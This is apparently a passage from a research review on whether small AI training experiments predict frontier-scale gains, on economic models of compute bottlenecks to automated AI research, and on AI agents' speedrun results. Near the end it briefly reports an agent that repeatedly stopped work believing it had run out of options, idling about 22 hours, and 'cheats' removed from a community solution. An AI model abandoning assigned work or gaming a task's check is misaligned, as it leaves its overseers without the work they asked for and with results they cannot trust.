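| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
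| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Josephson presents a combined gain of about 3.5x as progress available without much computation, but that gain was measured on the smaller model. It fell to 1.8x, less than half as large on a log scale, when the model roughly doubled in size. By the paper's definition, these gains don't look independent of computation. Short training runs may explain some of the fall.

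The 0.96x gain reported for sparse attention in the larger model is also odd. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline there (3.418 against 3.542), so the paper's method should give a gain above 1x.

### Where the large advances were first found

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all first appeared in training runs of around 10^19 FLOP. One H100 chip running at 40 percent of its capacity could complete such a run in about seven hours. The largest recent runs use about 50 million times as much compute. Greenblatt thinks the inventors probably found the ideas in even smaller runs.

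The figures that Sanderson and colleagues cite for the transformer support him, because their estimate of a 20x to 50x gain comes from training runs that any university could now afford. The original base model was trained with 3.3×10^18 FLOP and matched a rival trained with 7.7×10^19, a gain of 23x. The larger version was trained with 2.3×10^19 FLOP and matched a group of models that together took 1.2×10^21, a gain of 52x.

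Greenblatt also objected that the experiments tested only one compute-dependent advance, multi-query attention, and tested it for the wrong thing. (The current version of the paper adds sparse attention.) A transformer's attention layers have many parallel parts, called heads, and each normally stores its own record of the text. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one record, which saves memory when people use the model but isn't meant to lower the loss in training. With 32 heads, the record is 32 times smaller, which an engineer can calculate without training a model.

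He also conceded that large single advances are probably easier to notice than typical ones, so inventors find them earlier and at smaller scale. He added that the versions of these advances used in today's models may have needed larger experiments, and that unpublished improvements inside companies may be less predictable.

The researcher Tom Davidson had already raised a similar objection, arguing that companies can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. But a hundred H100s running for a week supply only about 2.4×10^22 FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute used in a frontier run. If researchers can find the large advances with that much compute, they don't need frontier runs to do it.

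Greenblatt seems right that small experiments can reveal compute-dependent advances, and Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may first identify them that way. But Sanderson and colleagues are still right that a single small test can be wrong about whether a change helps or hurts. A company that rejected everything that hurt a 50-million-parameter model would have rejected sparse attention. Greenblatt's examples also don't show that anybody used the early runs to predict how much these ideas would help at 10^25 FLOP.

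### Optimisers whose advantage shrinks

Gains can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the newer optimisers were claimed to give a 1.4x to 2x speedup. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately and measured how much more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss.

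The largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4x in the smallest models and only about 1.1x in the largest, which used about 85 times as much computation at the same number of tokens per parameter. Muon, one of the fastest optimizers, had given a 1.26x speedup on a 124-million-parameter model in the speedrun, which fits the small-scale results. At 1.2 billion parameters, models trained with Muon did no better on a set of benchmarks than those trained with AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

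Many of the gains claimed for new optimisers were not real, because the baseline was badly tuned. Several papers compared their optimiser with AdamW run at settings taken from GPT-3, but changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast in a model of 100 million parameters. If someone repeats such a comparison more carefully in a larger model, a gain that came from poor tuning may look like one that fails to transfer.

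*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a more favourable result for Muon, which needed 10 to 15 percent less text than AdamW (a gain of 1.11x to 1.18x) in tests at five model sizes from 100 million to 4 billion parameters. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' result at 1.2 billion parameters but makes the predicted reversal at 7 billion less likely. The developers of Kimi K2 also chose a variant of Muon for a much larger run, but this doesn't show how much computation it saved.

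Even a correct forecast of the loss may not show which optimiser is better. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on more specific data. The AdamW models did better than the Muon models once pre-training had used enough text, and larger models reached that point at fewer tokens per parameter. Companies train on far more text than Chinchilla proportions require, so they could be past that point.

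### Changes to the transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase, on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most brought no improvement. The study mainly tested whether gains carry over to a different codebase, so it is weaker evidence about whether they hold in larger training runs.

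Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the earlier test with newer ideas and two model sizes. They trained 19 modified models (20 by their count, which includes the baseline) of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each, and compared their average scores on twelve benchmarks with the baseline's. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, remained after a correction for the fact that some changes will look good by chance in so many comparisons.

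They then trained some of the models again at 3 billion parameters. One of the two successful changes, HybridNorm, made training break down in all three attempts. In the nine modified models that finished, changes that had helped still helped and those that had hurt still hurt. The seven that helped ranked in a different order, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two scales. But with only seven items, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.4 in either direction, and most of these gains were close to the noise, so the new order is weak evidence that scale changes the ranking.

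Zhao and colleagues trained every method with the same learning rate and other settings, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. AttnRes, proposed by the Kimi team in 2026, scored 6 points below the baseline. The Kimi team presumably found that it helped, so the low score may come from the settings or the implementation.

Small tests that measure only loss can also miss large drops in benchmark scores. Switching to sigmoid attention, for example, raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points.

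### Why Kaplan and colleagues were wrong

Small experiments can mislead an entire field, as they did on model size. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from such experiments that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the computation used in training, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of about 0.50. With a million times more computation, Kaplan's rule makes the model 24,000 times larger and gives it 42 times as much text, while Hoffmann's rule increases both a thousandfold. Following Kaplan's rule would have increased the computation developers needed by an estimated factor of 3.7 by 2023.

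Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the error to Kaplan's parameter count, which left out the embeddings that convert each token into numbers. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with one million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its embeddings, while a model with a billion others has only about 47 million. The second model is a thousand times larger than the first by Kaplan's count, but only about 180 times larger when embeddings are included. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's count to Hoffmann's equation, over the model sizes Kaplan had studied, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

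Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the error by training models and then corrected its causes in turn. These are their exponents for one dataset, RefinedWeb:

| Stage | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up in small models | 0.60 |
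| Also matching the decline in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decline in learning rate | 0.50 |

During warm-up, the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. He also used large batches, so a small model trained efficiently would have updated its parameters only a few hundred times.

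These mistakes did the most harm in the smallest models, which is why they changed the slope of the fitted line. A mistake that cost every model the same factor would have moved the line without tilting it, and the forecast for large models would still have had the right slope. (Porian and colleagues start from a higher exponent than Pearce and Song because they reproduce Kaplan's result before he adjusted it for batch size. This may be why they need more causes to explain it.)

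Porian and colleagues also used small experiments, and they still recovered Hoffmann's exponent. Their largest runs used 2.6×10^19 FLOP, about 23,000 times less than Chinchilla's training run. Kaplan's error is therefore stronger evidence against careless small experiments than against small experiments in general. But Porian and colleagues already knew Hoffmann's result, which makes it easier to know when to stop making corrections.

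### Tuning small models

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that poor tuning explains why scaling laws often seem to fail in small models. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but its predictions were imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

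Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher picking settings at random therefore needs about four times as many tries at the smaller size to have the same chance of finding a good one. If the default settings suit a new method but not the old one, an untuned comparison will show a large gain that fades as the model grows.

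As a trial, Lourie and colleagues revisited whether to normalise signals before or after each layer, a question the field took years to settle. Their small models correctly showed that normalising before the layer works better as models grow. Lourie and colleagues are more cautious about predicting the size of a gain, because small errors compound when a fitted line extends far beyond the data.

Their method also assumes that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they reach equal loss. Zhao and colleagues' result for sigmoid attention suggests that this assumption can fail for changes to attention. The method covers changes to the model, so it doesn't show whether a dataset that works better for small models also works better for large ones. Mohri and colleagues' results on filtering suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

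### Predicting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve because scores on a test can't rise forever. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the computation needed to get halfway there, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

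Two methods' curves can cross, so the method that leads in a short run can fall behind in a longer one. Suppose both start at zero with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway there after 1,000 hours of chip time, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and gets halfway after 3,000. At 1,000 hours the first leads by 0.25 to 0.15, but the second overtakes it at 9,000. Khatri and colleagues saw such crossings in practice with larger batches and longer reasoning, both of which slowed early progress but raised the final score.

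Their forecasts were accurate for methods that trained stably. They predicted an 8-billion-parameter model's performance up to 100,000 hours from the first 50,000 hours of its run, and a larger mixture-of-experts model's performance up to 45,000 hours from the first 16,000. Such forecasts are useful for abandoning a bad method partway through a run, but extending a run of the same model by a factor of two or three is much easier than predicting a large model's results from a small model's.

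One of their results shows why moving between models is harder. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their original recipe. In the improved recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one. A developer who tested it only on the smaller model with the improved recipe might have dropped it.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that varies model size. The researchers find the best settings in small and medium runs, fit laws for how those settings should change, and check the predictions with 10 times more computation. At 100 times more, testing alternatives would take too much computation, so they run only the recommended configuration and compare its score with the forecast. This comparison can confirm that the large run scored as predicted, but not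 that the chosen settings were the best available.

### The cost of a series of models

Companies test ideas on progressively larger models to reduce the risk that gains from small experiments disappear in large runs. In a 2025 podcast that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described how researchers try many ideas in small runs, test the promising ones in medium and then larger runs, and add those that still help to the final recipe together.

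With 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule gives C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so doubling the model's size quadruples the cost. The first four sizes below are the ones Wen and colleagues used:

| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP for one run | Time on one H100 at 40% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.6 billion | 2.0×10^18 | 1.4 hours |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 1.1×10^19 | 8 hours |
| 520 million | 10.4 billion | 3.2×10^19 | 23 hours |
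| 1.2 billion | 24 billion | 1.7×10^20 | 5 days |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9×10^21 | 6 months |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9×10^23 | 47 years |

One run at each of the first four sizes takes 2.2×10^20 FLOP, or 4.4×10^20 with a matching baseline for each. Even the larger figure is less than a millionth of the compute in a 5×10^26 FLOP frontier run. Thorough tuning also takes little compute at the smallest sizes. Trying 256 settings at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would take about 5×10^19 FLOP, less than a third of the compute for one run at 1.2 billion parameters.

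The largest runs use most of the compute in a full series of experiments. A company might try 1,000 ideas at 130 million parameters with 16 settings each, 50 at 1.2 billion with four settings each, and five at 7 billion, then test the combined recipe once at 70 billion. The first three stages would use about 3×10^22 FLOP each, and the final run would use 5.9×10^23, or 86 percent of the total. Doubling the number of ideas in the first stage would increase the total by only about 5 percent.

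Precision is a bigger problem than cost at small model sizes. Suppose a researcher measures an idea's gain at 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters, each with a standard error of 3 percent, and extrapolates in a straight line to 5×10^26 FLOP. Even if the true relationship is straight, the forecast has a standard error of about 16 percent. A forecast of 10x would still indicate a large gain. But for a forecast of 1.2x, one standard error either way spans about 1.0x to 1.4x, so the researcher couldn't be confident that the idea would help at all.

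Small gains are easier to predict together than individually. If ten ideas each have a forecast of 1.2x and their errors are independent, the combined forecast is 6.2x, with a range of about 3.7x to 10x. A company could be fairly sure that the whole set would help without knowing which ideas were responsible. But the errors don't cancel if they are all in the same direction. The fastest optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested all lost much of their advantage as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters, and a company that had combined many gains of that kind in its forecast would have overestimated its progress.

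## How far research progress depends on computation for experiments

If AI systems take over research work, AI companies could soon have far more research labour. They couldn't expand experiment compute, the computation they use for research runs, nearly as quickly, because that takes more chips and data centres. How much the extra labour would achieve depends partly on whether it can make up for a shortage of experiments. The evidence conflicts. Most published innovations took little computation to develop, but companies spend far more on other research and development than on their final training runs.

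### The computation behind published innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that went into pre-training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he found the original paper and added up the FLOP of the experiments it reports. These are some of his estimates:

| Innovation | Year | FLOP |
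|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0×10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0×10^19 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6×10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2×10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1×10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2×10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9×10^23 |

The amount of computation used to develop an innovation is a poor guide to its value. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took almost 10,000 times as much computation to develop as the transformer. The experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5×10^24 FLOP in total, or 0.3 percent of a 5×10^26 FLOP training run.

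Barnett also recorded the capacity of the chips the researchers used, because some innovations need many chips but little computation. Sequence parallelism, for example, divides a model's calculations among chips without changing the results. Its developers didn't have to train a whole model to test it, but they used hardware with the capacity of about 350 H100s.

He then checked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict caps on computation. Either a cap at the FLOP used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

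This conclusion looks weaker for recent innovations. A cap of 2×10^21 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-2, would have allowed 21 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 but none of the eight from 2024. The hardware result doesn't cover the 2024 innovations, because Barnett had no hardware figures for them.

The computation used per innovation grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x), leaving out the nine innovations that needed negligible FLOP. Computation per dollar rose only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP.

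But researchers may use more computation simply because they have it. Barnett points out that his figures are a lower bound on the computation researchers used, since papers rarely report failed experiments, but not on the computation they needed. The figures also leave out much of the later testing at scale. For example, his estimate for the Chinchilla scaling laws can't include training the Chinchilla model itself, which took about 6×10^23 FLOP.

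### How companies divide their computation

Company accounts include failed and unpublished experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for users. The final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost only about $500 million. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The totals come from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, so they include projections for the rest of the year.

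Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese companies that published accounts before listing their shares:

| Company and period | Spending on R&D computation | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
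| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the share falls to about 12 percent.

These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP, because chips sit idle between experiments and when jobs fail, whereas engineers keep them busy during a final run. Even so, at $2 an hour for an H100 running at 20 percent of its capacity, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would buy about 1.6×10^27 FLOP. That is roughly a thousand times Barnett's estimate for all 36 innovations combined.

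More recent reports don't separate experiments from final training runs. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) reports from leaked accounts that OpenAI's total research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025.

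There is some evidence that experiments are taking up a growing share of OpenAI's R&D computation. According to Epoch AI, the company's spending on R&D computation was expected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, although the final training run for GPT-5 used less computation than the one for GPT-4.5.

This spending shows that companies find experiments worth paying for, but not how much progress they would lose with fewer experiments and more researchers. That depends on how well additional researchers can replace experiments.

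### Two ways to model labour and experiments

Economists often combine research labour L and experiment compute K into a single quantity, research effort F. The simpler of the two standard formulas is the Cobb-Douglas function:

F = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

The exponent γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much computation matters. If γ is 0.5 and computation stays fixed, ten times the labour gives √10 (about 3.2) times the research effort. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by about 3.2 again, however scarce computation becomes relative to labour.

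The second formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets economists vary how easily one input replaces the other:

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computation, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more computation per worker. When σ is above 1, labour and computation are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computation. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computation caps research effort. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

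With γ = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1, extra labour raises research effort as follows:

| σ | 10x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.893 | 2.9x | 16x | 325x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x | no limit |

The ceiling can be very high when σ is only slightly below 1. Whether σ is 0.893 or 1 makes little difference if research labour increases tenfold, but the exact value matters much more if AI increases it a thousandfold.

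OpenAI's accounts allow a guess at γ. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that minimises its costs spends a fraction γ of its research budget on computation. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for computation from the $7.81 billion of research and development spending in 2024 leaves about $2.8 billion for staff and other costs. If $4.5 billion went on computation other than final runs, γ is about 0.6. Ten times the labour with the same computation would then give about 2.5 times the research effort. The guess is rough because the two spending figures come from different documents and may not cover the same things.

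Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the CES formula to many separate research tasks instead of two inputs. If σ between tasks is 0.5 and AI does half of them perfectly at no cost, his formula implies that research would speed up only fourfold, because people would still have to do the other half. This limit is higher than the 2x in the table because Jones assumes that a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. A company with a fixed stock of chips can't use its savings to buy more experiments.

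### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in computation per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computation. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and computation strong substitutes.

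They then tried a second version, in which researchers have to run experiments close in size to the largest training runs. What matters in this version is the number of such experiments a company can afford:

E = x · K_research / K_training

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of a final run, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

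A hypothetical example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose that over several years the price of computation falls tenfold, wages double and staff numbers rise fivefold, while research and training computation both grow 10,000-fold. Labour becomes 20 times more expensive relative to computation, and computation per worker rises 2,000-fold. This very strong response implies an elasticity of substitution between labour and computation (σ) of about 2.5 (log 2,000 / log 20).

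The same calculation can be done with the number of near-frontier experiments instead. Each experiment uses 10,000 times more computation at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 1,000 times as much, or 500 times as much relative to wages. The company can still afford as many experiments as before, so experiments per worker fall only fivefold. This is a small drop for such a large price increase, and it implies a σ of about 0.26 (log 5 / log 500).

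The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was a third of training computation at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, even though it is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

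The one-third ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. In Epoch AI's breakdown for the same year, spending on everything except final runs was about nine times spending on those runs. Using a constant ratio of nine instead of one-third would not change σ, but a ratio that changed over time would, and the figures for GPT-5 suggest that the ratio has changed since then.

The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.893, just below the boundary between substitutes and complements. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7. They had only 27 observations in total and had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements.

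Which version is closer to the truth depends mainly on whether gains found in small experiments hold in large training runs. Barnett's data suggest something in between. The computation used for published innovations grew by 2.5x a year, while training computation for notable models grew by 4.1x. Experiments did get larger, but they shrank by almost 40 percent a year relative to the models they were meant to improve. (The comparison is loose, because many of the papers came from outside the companies that trained the largest models.)

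Economists have still not settled how far research progress depends on computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list it as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data and the computation needed for training and for running AI workers. Tadepalli leaves it out of his model and says that his results therefore don't show when this bottleneck would prevent an intelligence explosion.

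### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt argued that researchers can find large advances in small experiments, but he still expects a shortage of computation to slow them considerably. He estimates that if a company kept the same human researchers but had a fifth of the computation, algorithmic progress would be about 2x slower. If AI did all the research, the same cut would make progress about 3.5x slower.

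The first estimate comes from a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.5 on computation, which gives 5^0.5, or 2.2x. An exponent of 0.43, which he derives from a survey for the *AI 2027* forecast, gives 2.0x.

A cut in computation would slow automated research more than human research because AI workers also run on chips. With a fifth of the computation, a company would have a fifth as many AI workers as well as fewer experiments. Greenblatt assumes that adding parallel workers helps less than speeding up existing ones, because parallel workers get in each other's way or duplicate work, so he gives the number of workers an exponent of only 0.25. Adding the exponent of 0.5 for experiments gives 0.75, which means research would be 5^0.75, or about 3.3, times slower. He raises this to 3.5 because he thinks experiments will matter more once labour is plentiful.

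Under the same exponents, ten times as many AI workers with the same experiment compute would speed up progress by only 10^0.25, or 1.8x. Making the existing workers ten times faster would speed it up by 3.2x.

Greenblatt's figures are guesses about the effects of moderate changes from present conditions, and even good measurements of those effects would be little guide to the effects of larger changes. For example, in the CES formula with equal weights, cutting experiment compute to a fifth slows human research by 1.8x if σ is 2.58 and by 3x if σ is 0.5. A thousandfold increase in labour would speed it up by 330x if σ is 2.58 but only 2x if σ is 0.5.

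### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Better researchers could run fewer experiments on ideas that fail. Records from the chess engine Stockfish suggest how much computation this might save. Volunteers' computers played about five million test games for each patch the developers kept, but a patch worth 1 Elo needs only about 370,000 games to pass its tests. If the developers had tested only good patches of that size, they would have needed about a thirteenth of the games. They could make this reduction only once. With no failed tests left to avoid, finding twice as many improvements would take twice as many tests.

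Researchers could also run smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, shrinking experiments by a fixed factor doesn't change the bottleneck. If each experiment is a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand times as many, but extra labour still can't increase that number. To escape the limit, AI workers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, and chance variation between runs limits how far they could go.

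A third reply is that algorithmic progress reduces the computation that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months. At that pace, an experiment on a model of a given ability would need a quarter as much computation a year later.

This saving does not occur in Whitfill and Wu's second version. If a company uses its efficiency gains to train a better model with the same computation, an experiment a tenth the size of the final run still takes as many FLOP as before. The reply works only if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability while the best models improve.

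Scale-dependent gains weaken this reply further, because they reduce the computation needed for large runs more than for small experiments. Forethought calculated a 13-month doubling time for runs of 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, an experiment of that size would still need about half its original computation after a year.

Whether experiments come to need less compute could matter more than the exact value of σ. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency gives a company ten times as many AI workers and lets it run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Research effort then rises tenfold in both formulas, because labour and experiments have grown by the same factor. If the gain increases only the number of workers, effort rises 3.2x under Cobb-Douglas and 1.8x with a σ of 0.5.

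## What AI agents have achieved on benchmark-sized research tasks

Compute constrains benchmark-sized tasks less than it constrains a whole laboratory. METR interviewed two leading nanoGPT speedrun contestants, who had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." AI agents should do well at such tasks, since they can work around the clock and test hundreds of ideas. Since late 2025 they have found many small improvements, but so far no large innovation.

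A year earlier, agents had trouble even reproducing known improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce each of 19 speedrun records when given the code for the previous one. In some versions, the agents also got hints about what to change. The best agents recovered less than half of the speedup people had achieved.

### Speedrun records credited to agents

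By April 2026, people had used AI agents to set four speedrun records, all with systems that small teams had built specifically for machine-learning research.

| Record | System | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better division of work among chips, adjustable skip connections |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one piece of chip code |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient memory access in low-level code |
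| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter passages early in training |

METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted from existing work. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the model's settings, a bug people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. METR classed a third of the records after the first 20 as inventions, so four records picked at random from that period would include no inventions about 20 percent of the time. Nobody knows how much the human partners contributed, or how many failed attempts and how much computation each record took.

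In June 2026, Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, reported a larger gain in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, cutting the record by 2.2 seconds, or about 2.8 percent. That is roughly twice the average gain from a late record. At METR's estimate of $2,500 of human labour per 1 percent, the same gain would have cost about $7,000.

### Autoresearch on nanochat

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler system. An agent edits the training script for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks its loss. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and starts the next experiment from the new version. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

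Karpathy left an agent running for two days on nanochat, his low-cost replication of GPT-2. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3 percent. By comparison, Stockfish's developers kept about 1.5 percent of the changes they tested for version 15. Garry's List gives an interim count of 29 changes kept after 276 experiments. If both counts describe the same run, some of the early gains didn't last.

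The agent searched on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a 24-layer one. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is a speedup of 1.12x, or an average of about 0.6 percent per change. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Karpathy described the changes as additive, meaning they still helped when combined.

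This is encouraging evidence that improvements found on small models transfer to larger ones, but it covers only a small increase in scale. The larger model was still tiny by AI companies' standards, and Karpathy's overall result doesn't show which of the 20 changes helped it.

A second round of autoresearch cut the time to 1.65 hours by 14 March, according to an automated summary of the project by RepoPilot. The two rounds together gave a speedup of 1.22x. For the previous leaderboard entry, people had cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a speedup of 1.37x, just by switching to a different public dataset. On a log scale, that speedup was about one and a half times as large as the agent's combined speedup.

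Other developers have since built on Karpathy's setup. In a shared project called autoresearch@home, dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked together on the five-minute task. Recursive removed some minor cheats from the project's best solution and compared it with one from its own system. Recursive's solution reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3x faster than the project's did.

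Recursive found that its best solutions combined many changes, including to the architecture, the optimiser and the compiler settings. One of the biggest gains came from a richer short-term memory for the preceding text. These results come from the company's own tests, although it published the code. Amazon, which has a $410 million deal to supply Recursive with computing, repeats the results in its publicity.

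Agents can make much larger gains when they start from a poor solution. Recursive's system also started from a plain transformer trained with AdamW and still beat the community's best result. But the company accepts that its models may already have known many of the published techniques.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an evolutionary search in which language models proposed ideas and an automated system tested them. The search found a post-training method that scored 69.4 percent, against 48.0 percent for a standard one, and a faster nanoGPT training recipe that took 19.7 minutes. The speedrun record was already under two minutes, so much of the available improvement was probably well known, though the two setups may not be directly comparable.

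### Agents with and without the human record

The speedrun has another track in which contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate. They try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect, a company that is training models to do autonomous research, has run two large experiments on this track.

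*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) used two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Over two weeks, the agents completed about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude reached the speedrun's target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990.

That is a gain of about 2 percent, and it relied heavily on human work. The agents could read other contestants' submissions, and Claude's best solution included Contra-Muon, a recent variant of Muon. Claude found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect had to restart it, which made it check the latest submissions again.

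In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also needed supervision, and humans intervened about 100 times in total. Claude repeatedly decided it had run out of options and stopped, which left it idle for about 22 hours of its first session.

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 further runs with 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access. They started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. Some of the best results were:

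| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |
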